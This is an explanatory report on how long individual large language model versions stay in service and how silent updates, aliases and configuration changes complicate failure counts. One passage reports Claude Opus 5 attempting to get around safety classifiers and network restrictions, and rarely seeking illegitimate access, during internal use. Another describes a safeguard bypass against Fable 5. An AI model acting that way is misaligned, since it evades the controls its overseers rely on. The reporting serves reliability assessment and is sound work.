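# How much use a single AI model version receives before it is replaced, and what that use shows about its reliability

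## What counts as a version, and what counts as use

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Companies run these models as services on their own computers. People use them by typing messages into ChatGPT or Claude, and programs use them by sending requests through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software call another. Developers replace these models often, adjust them while they are in service, and run several at once.

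United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which draws on an analysis by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, reports that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or some 29,000 a second. Before a release, testers examine one particular model. Some of these messages go to that model, and others go to its predecessor, to a cheaper model, or to the same model after its developer has rewritten the instructions it is given. The total therefore can't be read as one model's safety record, as millions of flight hours might be for an aircraft type. The evaluated version may have handled only a small part of the total, and how small depends on what counts as the same version and what counts as one use.

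### Snapshot, alias and served configuration

A snapshot is one fixed set of model weights (the numbers a network learns in training), released under an identifier that the provider intends never to change. Anthropic, which develops Claude, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier; an updated model gets a new one. Older identifiers include a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Identifiers from the 4.6 generation on have no date, but each still refers to a single snapshot. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that an undated identifier such as claude-sonnet-4-6 points to whichever version is newest.

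An alias is a name that the provider may point at a different snapshot over time. For example, the undated claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that release. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes an "auto-updated alias" that always points to the latest stable Gemini model. Companies use these terms differently, however. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) refers to a "chat-latest snapshot" but says the company will regularly update the underlying model, which makes chat-latest an alias. A customer who has logged only an alias cannot tell afterwards which weights produced a response.

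The same snapshot can give users different results if other parts of the served configuration change. The served configuration is everything that shapes a response: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation), safety classifiers that screen requests and answers, decoding settings that control how the model picks its next word, tools, and the routing of requests between models.

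Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, has fixed weights, but the system prompt that starts every conversation in the Claude apps can change. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes one text dated 30 October and another dated 9 November. The later text mentions Claude Fable 5.2, a sibling model, where the earlier one mentions Fable 5.1. Someone who chatted with Opus 5 in the apps before and after the change used the same snapshot, under the same name, in two served configurations. Developers using the API were unaffected, because Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that these updates apply only outside the API. Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for its current models, and some chats use that version when web search is off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

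Some prompt edits are trivial, such as a new product name, but others concern the model's behaviour. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that on 19 November 2025 Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both already in service, telling the models that they need not apologise to someone who is insulting them.

The same weights can have different failure rates in different configurations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model gave a harmless response to 96.34% of harmful test requests on the API without a system prompt, and to 98.54% on claude.ai with a near-final version of the production prompt. The share of harmful requests that got some help was therefore less than half as large on claude.ai (1.46%, against 3.66% on the API), though the model also refused more innocent requests there (0.47%, against 0.09%). The prompt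 may not explain all of the difference, because the API figures pool runs with and without "thinking", in which the model works through its reasoning before it answers, while claude.ai offers Opus 5 only with thinking on. Both sets of figures also leave out the real-time monitors that Anthropic adds in production.

A model version usually means a release as its developer names it. For recording failures, a safer unit is the served configuration, which includes both the model snapshot and the systems around it. This is harder for outsiders to track, because Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a fixed snapshot can change, occasionally with small differences in behaviour.

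### Exposure and its units

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, which can be much less than total use. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in its models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A message without an image could not have triggered the bug, so even a billion text-only messages would have counted as no exposure to it.

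People usually measure use in messages, tasks, tokens or hours. A task is a piece of work that a user wants done, which may take one message or forty. A token is a word or part of a word. Models read and write in tokens, and developers usually charge by the token. Hours suit systems that run continuously, such as voice assistants.

None of these units converts into another by simple multiplication. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the case of a customer-support model. One prompt and its answer may be the natural unit for a narrow service that sorts requests into categories, but resolving one billing dispute may take several turns. Each answer may be acceptable on its own, and the customer may still leave without a resolution. The model may also give a wrong figure in its third answer, correct it in the fourth, and still resolve the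 dispute.

Anthropic's child-safety tests of Opus 5 illustrate the difference. On the API, the model's response was harmless for 100% of single harmful requests. In conversations of several turns, where a simulated user gradually steered the model towards harm, it behaved appropriately throughout in 86% (give or take 4 points). The two test sets contain different material, so the gap is not due only to the unit being counted. Still, a reader who had only the first figure would have expected almost no bad conversations, when about one in seven went wrong. Anthropic's partial explanation is that the model tended to accept an innocent framing, especially over several turns, and refused once later turns made the bad intent clear.

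The same caution applies to rates that look tiny. While monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one output of the model, and an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a job) can produce a great many in one task. The rate per completion doesn't show how the attempts were spread across tasks. Suppose each task took 200 completions and the rate were exactly 0.01%. Attempts would turn up in about 2% of tasks if they fell at random, but in a much smaller share if they came in bunches.

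### Operational profile, failure and field evidence

Engineers have assessed the reliability of conventional software for decades, and Zhao, of Wuhan University and the University of Warwick, applies their vocabulary to language models. He defines reliability as the probability that a service will do what its users require, without failure, during future use under stated conditions. A failure is any case in which the service does not do what its users require, and anyone who makes a reliability claim has to specify which failures it covers. The oracle is the procedure used to decide whether a failure occurred. It may be a set of rules, a human reviewer or another model, and it can be wrong.

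The operational profile is how often each kind of request occurs in actual use, under the conditions in which it occurs. For a deterministic program with a perfect oracle, the chance that the next request fails is

p = Σ P(x) · F(x),

where the sum runs over all possible requests x, P(x) is the probability that a user makes request x, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on it and 0 if not. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so F(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1.

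The same software can therefore be reliable for some users and unreliable for others. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from a given operational profile. This probability is conditional on a stated definition of failure and a stated scoring method. In their evaluation, as Zhao reports it, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine requests in ten resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the model would fail on about 13% of them. With the proportions reversed, it would fail on about 41%. These mixes are assumed for illustration, since nobody measured how often real users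 ask either sort of question.

Real usage profiles also change over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that, in a small sample of ChatGPT accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. Even an unchanged configuration would therefore have received a different mix of requests by then.

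Field evidence is what real use, rather than testing before release, shows about a system's failures. Its great advantage is that the requests come from the operational profile itself. Testers who look for faults deliberately pick hard or suspicious cases, and the number of faults they find is a poor guide to how often users will meet one. Zhao illustrates this with a 1984 study by E. N. Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused trouble only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2.

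Zhao wants assessors' claims to identify the service version, the version of the scoring procedure, the conditions of use, and the changes that call for reassessment. The assessed service includes the weights, system prompt, decoding, retrieval, filters, caching and routing. In his hypothetical example, a company accepts version *v* of a billing assistant only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%. The estimate is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance. Zhao offers the whole scheme as a research agenda that nobody has yet validated. The need to name the version does not depend on the untested parts, because a new prompt or new weights can alter F(x) for any request, and the old p then describes a system that is no longer in use. Zhao does not call for an equally extensive assessment of every release. He suggests light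 monitoring, with fuller assessment after "material" changes, and largely leaves it to the assessor to decide which changes are material.

### The rule of three

Suppose a version has handled N uses and nobody has seen a failure. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of N clean uses in a row is (1 − p)^N. The largest p that is still compatible with the clean record, at the 95% level, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

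(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/N, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 30,000 failure-free uses, the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and the true rate may be far lower. ChatGPT as a whole was receiving about 30,000 messages every second in mid-2025, which is plenty for measuring common failures. Showing with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion messages takes three billion failure-free messages, and then it matters a lot whether they all went to the same version.

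The derivation assumes that the uses are independent. If the 30,000 messages belong to 3,000 conversations, and each conversation goes well or badly as a whole, N is 3,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000. The derivation also assumes that the system did not change. If the provider had replaced the system prompt halfway through, each configuration would have 15,000 clean uses and a limit of 1 in 5,000, unless somebody could justify pooling the two. It assumes too that someone sees every failure, which is doubtful when a failure is a plausible false answer that the user believes. Missed and late failures require a correction, which raises the limit. Applying the limit to future use also assumes that people will keep asking for the same mix of things.

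### From total use to one version's record

A hypothetical service receives a billion messages a day and keeps one version in use for 60 days, so it receives 60 billion messages in that time. On day 30 the provider rewrites the system prompt without announcing it, which leaves 30 billion messages for each configuration. Other models answer nine-tenths of the traffic, so the version answers only three billion messages under each configuration. If all three billion were independent and free of failures, the rule of three would support a failure rate below one in a billion. But no one reads that many messages, and if reviewers checked a random 30,000 and found no failures, the rule would support only a rate below 1 in 10,000.

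## How long a version stays in service

Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, was Anthropic's newest Opus model for 60 days, until Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September. Opus 5 stayed available, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 24 July 2027 as the earliest date the company might retire it, so it will be in service for at least a year.

### The stages of a version's life

A version may start in a limited preview, open only to selected customers. For example, Microsoft, which sells other companies' models through its Azure cloud, lists Claude Mythos Preview as a "gated research preview". At general release, the version becomes available to any customer. Some versions are shut down before general release. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview for developers in November 2025 and shut it down less than four months later.

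In a chat app, the provider usually makes a new version the default, so people get it without choosing it. When a successor becomes the default, the older version becomes a legacy model, which still works but receives no more updates. Deprecation is the announcement that the provider will retire the model, usually on a stated date. Once the model is retired, requests to it fail.

Companies label the stages of a model's retirement differently. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a deprecated model has a shutdown date and works until then. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls roughly the same stage "Legacy". On 8 October 2026, Google declared Gemini 3.7 Flash deprecated and was already sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A deprecated model may therefore keep working for another six months or already be out of service.

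A version gets most of its use while it is the default, because people who never open the model menu move to the successor as soon as the provider switches them. Some use continues after the switch, because software that names a particular model keeps calling it until someone edits the code. But providers also make old models harder to use. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, new customers cannot use legacy models, AWS may cut off existing customers after 15 days of inactivity, and the model's developer may raise the price for the last months. In September 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before.

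Release dates are easier to establish than changes of default, so the release of a successor has to serve as a rough stand-in for the end of the default period. Google released Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 18 November 2025 but did not point its alias gemini-pro-latest at the model until 21 January 2026, 64 days later. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out 29 days after that, so developers who used the alias got a different model for about two-thirds of the 93 days when Gemini 3 Pro was the newest Pro model. The stand-in overstates the default period in this case, but it can also understate it if a provider keeps the old default for a while after the new release.

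### Fourteen versions

The shutdown dates and most of the release dates below come from the developers. Those release dates are from a changelog or the date in the model's identifier. Microsoft gives version dates for the "chat-latest" models, whose names have no date. The release dates for several Claude models come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models.

| Version | Release | Successor's release | Shutdown | Days to successor | Days to shutdown |
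|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.5-preview | 27 Feb 2025 | 14 Apr 2025 (GPT-4.1) | 14 Jul 2025 | 46 | 137 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 7 Aug 2025 | 13 Nov 2025 (GPT-5.1) | due 11 Dec 2026 | 98 | 491 |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | 13 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 (GPT-5.2) | due 1 Apr 2027 | 28 | 504 |
| gpt-5.1-chat-latest | 13 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 Jul 2026 | 28 | 252 |
| gpt-5.2-chat-latest | 11 Dec 2025 | 3 Mar 2026 | 10 Aug 2026 | 82 | 242 |
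| gpt-5.3-chat-latest | 3 Mar 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 10 Aug 2026 | 63 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 5 Aug 2025 (Opus 4.1) | 15 Jun 2026 | 75 | 389 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 24 Nov 2025 (Opus 4.5) | 5 Aug 2026 | 111 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 17 Feb 2026 (Sonnet 4.6) | due 30 Nov 2026 | 141 | 427 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 1 Sep 2026 (Fable 5.1) | not before 9 Jun 2027 | 84 | at least 365 |
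| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 22 Sep 2026 (Opus 5.5) | not before 24 Jul 2027 | 60 | at least 365 |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 (3.1 Pro) | 9 Mar 2026 | 93 | 111 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 19 May 2026 | 21 Jul 2026 (3.6 Flash) | 8 Oct 2026 (rerouted) | 63 | 142 |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 2 Sep 2026 (3.8 Flash) | 8 Oct 2026 (rerouted) | 20 | 56 |

The successor arrived within ten weeks in half of these rows. The selection favours short-lived versions, so this isn't an industry average. Still, the gap between the last two columns is large even for the major releases. GPT-5.1 will have been available for 504 days, but it was OpenAI's newest numbered model for only 28 of them, less than 6%.

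Even the shorter span may overstate how long each chat-latest model stayed in service. Microsoft lists two dated versions of its GPT-5.2 chat model, from 11 December 2025 and 10 February 2026, so the 82 days in the table probably cover two models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has also kept the identifier deepseek-chat since May 2024 while moving it through several versions.

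### Shorter lives or more frequent releases?

Releases have become more frequent. Anthropic's Opus models, from Opus 4 to Opus 5, were the newest Opus for 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days respectively. The gaps between Google's Flash releases shrank far more. Gemini 3.5 Flash came 153 days after Gemini 3 Flash, and the next three gaps were 63, 23 and 20 days.

Total lifetimes have fallen too, but the decline seems to have stopped. At OpenAI, counting from the date in the model's identifier to the shutdown date, the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 lasted 1,228 days and the first GPT-4o snapshot lasted 893. GPT-4.1 will last 640 days and GPT-5 will last 491. On Anthropic's own platform, the Claude 3 models of early 2024 lasted 508 days (Sonnet), 676 (Opus) and 774 (Haiku). The 2025 Claude models that have retired, or have a firm retirement date, last between 360 and 427 days.

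These numbers make the decline look larger than it is. A model released in 2025 has a known lifetime only if its developer has already decided to retire it, so the models that will last longest are missing. GPT-5.2, for example, came out in December 2025, and OpenAI had not announced its retirement by 18 November 2026. If OpenAI keeps to its rule of six months' notice, GPT-5.2 will last at least 523 days, longer than either GPT-5 or GPT-5.1.

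Google has postponed the retirement of some models. In a question on Google's forum, *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a developer gave 17 June 2026 as the planned end date for both models and complained that the newer ones were still previews. In April Google Cloud moved the date to 16 October. In September Google said it would keep serving the 2.5 models through its Gemini API "until further notice".

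The best evidence that lifetimes are still shrinking comes from Microsoft. Its June 2026 schedule keeps GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on Azure for 548 days each, about 18 months, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for about 12 months, a third less, though hosts do revise their plans. OpenAI and Anthropic now seem to keep their main models in service for between 12 and 17 months, while the time before a successor is released has dropped to about two months, so a version spends more of its life as an old model than it used to.

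AI companies kept releasing new versions in the autumn of 2026. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November. An edit to Opus 5's system prompt suggests that Fable 5.2 came out between 30 October and 9 November, in which case Fable 5.1 would have been the newest of its line for 59 to 69 days. The recommended replacement for an old model can change before that model shuts down. In August OpenAI recommended that GPT-5 customers move to gpt-5.6-sol, but by mid-November, when GPT-5 had not yet shut down, it was recommending gpt-6.1-sol.

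### Time at the top

An often-quoted figure for how long models last is about seven weeks. It comes from Epoch AI, which measured how long each model had the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmark results. GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the finding on 8 July, so the count runs to about June 2026.

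Epoch AI's seven-week figure measures how long a model leads, which is a poor measure of use. A model loses the lead when any company releases something better, but its own developer may keep serving it as the default for months. Other models are widely available without ever leading. Claude Opus 4.7 scored below GPT-5.4 Pro, which was already six weeks old, in Epoch's table, so it never led, but it was Anthropic's newest Opus for 42 days. The seven weeks is close to the roughly two months between releases, but this is partly a coincidence, because the first depends on competitors and the second on a company's own schedule.

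### How much notice customers get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, such as the chat-latest and Codex (programming) models. Previews may get as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI may give less notice if safety or legal compliance requires it.

OpenAI's notice periods don't always match these classes. GPT-4.5, a preview, got three months' notice. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI also gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with shutdown set for 14 January 2027. Neither is a preview, and Microsoft lists GPT-4.1 as generally available, so the six-month rule ought to have applied. OpenAI's list of shutdowns includes no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice.

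Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In 2025 it gave 181 days' notice for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and 189 for Claude 3 Opus. But in the five rounds of retirements it announced between December 2025 and September 2026, the notice was between 60 and 62 days.

Microsoft sets retirement dates well ahead. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 was about two months old and already had a retirement date of 23 April 2027. Google Cloud also publishes a retirement date, or an earliest possible one, beside the release date for stable Gemini models. Preview models get at least two weeks' notice before shutdown, according to a forum reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*. Google gave less notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, announcing its shutdown on 26 February 2026 and shutting it down 11 days later.

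A short notice period matters for reliability because customers need time to test the replacement on their own work. With 60 days' notice, a company that needs a month to collect enough cases has about a month left to find and fix problems.

### One model, several retirement dates

A model can also stay in service at another host after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026. AWS kept it until 10 September in most of its regions, 143 days longer, and set its end date in several others as 13 or 27 November. The dates differ because Anthropic gave its own customers 60 days' notice, while AWS keeps a model in its legacy stage for at least six months.

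A host can also retire a model before its developer does. AWS moved Claude Opus 4 to legacy status in October 2025, months before Anthropic deprecated it, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* lists its end date as 31 May 2026, 15 days before Anthropic's. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 was due to last 57 days longer at Microsoft than at OpenAI, but GPT-4.1 was due to end three months earlier at Microsoft.

Published retirement dates can conflict. Anthropic says its dates also apply on Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August, but Microsoft's June schedule listed it as available until 19 October. Microsoft may not have updated its list. AWS has replaced its general rule for models launched since 7 September 2026, and now sets the notice period and earliest end date separately for each one.

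A version can remain in use on other platforms after its developer shuts it down, so a count that stops at the shutdown date can be too low. AWS continued to serve Claude 3 Haiku for months after Anthropic had stopped, and Anthropic's own traffic figures would not include that use.

### An interrupted life: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was open only to a small group of partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to both models on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred access for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

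The suspension lasted a little over 18 days on Anthropic's own services, and customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry waited longer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds it down to two weeks, while McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days. Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it got its first error at 6:59 pm Pacific time on 12 June. Anthropic's status notice, preserved in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), went up about an hour earlier, at 00:50 UTC on 13 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, and Bove was reporting the return by 9:20 am Pacific time that day.

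Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, 84 days after the original release. Not counting the suspension, Fable 5 was the newest model of its line for about 65 days, three before the suspension and 62 after it. Its use probably varied over that time. From 1 to 7 July, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to pay for it with usage credits.

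The model was also served in a different configuration when it returned. During the suspension Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. By Anthropic's account it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. A programmer who asked Fable 5 for help with a bug might therefore have got an answer from Fable 5 on 10 June but from Opus 4.8 on 2 July.

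## Changes made under an unchanged name

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5's new safety classifier, so anyone counting the model's failures could restart the count from the date of the change. Other changes are silent updates, which are changes in a deployed system's behaviour that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and a date. An outsider who doesn't know about a silent update will combine the failures of two different systems in one count.

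### Layers of change

Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes that providers make after release into three layers. The model layer is the weights. A provider can train a model further, distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it), or quantize its weights (store each number less precisely so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run).

The system layer is the rest of the served configuration. The surface layer is the product, app or API through which people reach the model. An app may switch to another model during a conversation.

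| Layer | What can change | What a dated identifier fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training, distillation, quantization | The trained weights, if the provider keeps its promise; the numerical precision only if the provider states it |
| System | System prompt, classifiers, retrieval of documents, tools, routing, the computation allowed for each answer | Only what the provider expressly includes |
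| Surface | App against API, switches of model during a conversation | Nothing, unless the app states which snapshot it uses |

Quantization is a difficult case because two companies can serve the same trained weights at different precisions. Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, says it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4. Groq, another host, serves the same model without stating the precision. The system layer can also differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have.

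### What providers publish

To find out how much of this outsiders can follow, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The main scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. They also scored seven hosts on a separate set of four questions. The scorer used only public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a quoted passage for each score.

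Scores ranged from 8 (Meta) to 23 (OpenAI) out of 37 points, with a mean of 16.4. The counts for individual questions are more useful than the totals.

| What outsiders can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned identifiers in the API | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
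| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match an API response to the evaluation of the model that gave it | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The last row covers only companies that run both an API and a comparable chatbot. Companies received no credit in that row for a label such as "GPT-5", because it names a family of models.

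The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers the dated snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results, so an auditor who calls the API cannot tell whether they apply to the answers it returns.

Anthropic earned the single point for naming the tested snapshot, and only in part. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest result from several internal snapshots. Even with a perfect card, customers could not confirm that they were getting the tested snapshot, because the provider supplies the model name in an API response and they have no way to check it. The host Replicate provides a stronger link by identifying each deployment with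 a content hash, a code computed from its files, so an evaluator can later confirm that the deployment is identical to the one tested.

One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed. This uncertainty matters more for the totals than for the zeros, because the researchers searched for counterexamples to every zero. A low score means that an outsider could not have found out whether the company changed anything, and isn't evidence that it did.

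### Alias drift

DeepSeek made ten documented releases under the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months, or about one every two months. Customers could have followed the changes in its public notes. A customer who logged only the name for a year would have pooled the answers of about six models. If the first five never made a certain mistake and the sixth made it often, the pooled failure rate would have understated the current model's failure rate.

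Abraham and Bucknall's count of two companies in nine matters because customers can at least split old logs by date if a provider publishes which snapshot each alias points to. Otherwise, they have to guess from changes in the answers when the model changed.

### Log-probability tracking

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had shifted over several months. They compared explicitly different versions of each model, so the study did not show that a fixed version had changed.

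Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in models that should have stayed the same under a given name. Their method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every token in its vocabulary before it draws the next one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. For example, an ordinary response might show only the word "yes", while the log probabilities would also show that "yes" had a 61% chance and "no" had 30%.

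The monitor sends the single-letter prompt "x" and asks for one token. The log probabilities vary slightly between requests even when nobody has changed the model, partly because the provider processes requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. Checking whether today's numbers equal yesterday's would therefore raise an alarm every time.

Instead, the researchers collect N responses from each of two periods and average each token's log probability within each period. They then compute

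S = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where n is the number of different tokens that appeared, aᵢ is token i's average log probability in the first period and bᵢ is its average in the second. Suppose only two tokens appeared, with averages of −0.5 and −1.2 in the first period and −0.6 and −1.0 in the second. The differences are 0.1 and 0.2, so S is 0.15.

The researchers use a permutation test to check whether such a value is surprising. They pool all 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N, and compute S again, repeating this many times. If the model didn't change, the real split into "before" and "after" is no different from a random one, so S should be typical of the values from random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one, and a very small p-value is evidence of a change.

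The team tested the method on 290 deliberately altered copies of five small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They measured how well each method separated altered copies from originals, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, and repeatedly giving the models a short algebra test scored 0.878. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so it is uncertain whether log-probability tracking is more accurate, but it is clearly cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra test.

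### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints, each being one model as offered by one provider, across ten providers every hour for more than four months. They used a stricter rule than in the laboratory. They compared each run of 24 responses with the next and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so they probably missed many subtle changes.

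It still produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The last column of the table below is the time watched divided by the number of changes.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years watched | Suspected changes | Changes a year | Average days between changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 170 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 190 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 290 |
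| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 400 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 430 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 430 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | none seen |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | none seen |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | none seen |
| All | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 420 |

At Fireworks, 2.2 changes a year is an average of one every 166 days. If changes came at random at that rate, about 30% of 60-day periods would contain at least one, which is already a problem for a version that is the default for two months.

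The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of change for providers with no recorded changes. OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, so its rate was below about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year with 95% confidence, or one every 840 days. DeepSeek's single endpoint was watched for about a tenth of a year, which is too short to give a useful limit. These limits assume that endpoints change independently, which is doubtful when one company can upgrade the software behind all of its endpoints at once.

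Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. The rate of change also seems to have been higher for open models. If every endpoint at OpenAI, xAI and Azure served a closed model, open models had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years and closed models had 3 in 11.3, which makes the rate for open models about four times as high. The company that hosts an open model can quantize it differently, move it to other hardware or replace it, though a customer might expect fewer changes because the published weights stay the same.

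The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The changes counted are therefore still only suspected, and some may have been harmless. One at Chutes looks like a superficial change to how the system turns tokens into text. Two of the 37 also appear twice, once on a free endpoint and once on the paid endpoint for the same model.

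The method cannot monitor an endpoint that does not return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them, or 23%. The ten providers in the table do not include Anthropic or Google. The method also cannot detect a change that does not affect the first token, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. A provider could also recognise the monitor's unusual one-letter requests and treat them differently, though it would risk its reputation.

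### Methods that need only text

Most of the same team removed the need for log probabilities in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). They search for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. Even at the lowest randomness setting, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the endpoint then gives the same token every time. The monitor only has to send five of these prompts three times each and check whether the mixture has disappeared.

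The researchers found at least one suitable prompt for roughly three-quarters of 131 endpoints. Over 23 days, they monitored 53 endpoints chosen from an earlier list, and eight changed. That is one change per 152 endpoint-days, compared with about one per 420 in the earlier study. Eight changes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the researchers favoured cheap endpoints, which may be less stable than others.

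Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight. On 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model. The old name contains a size and a version number, so most customers would have taken it for a fixed snapshot.

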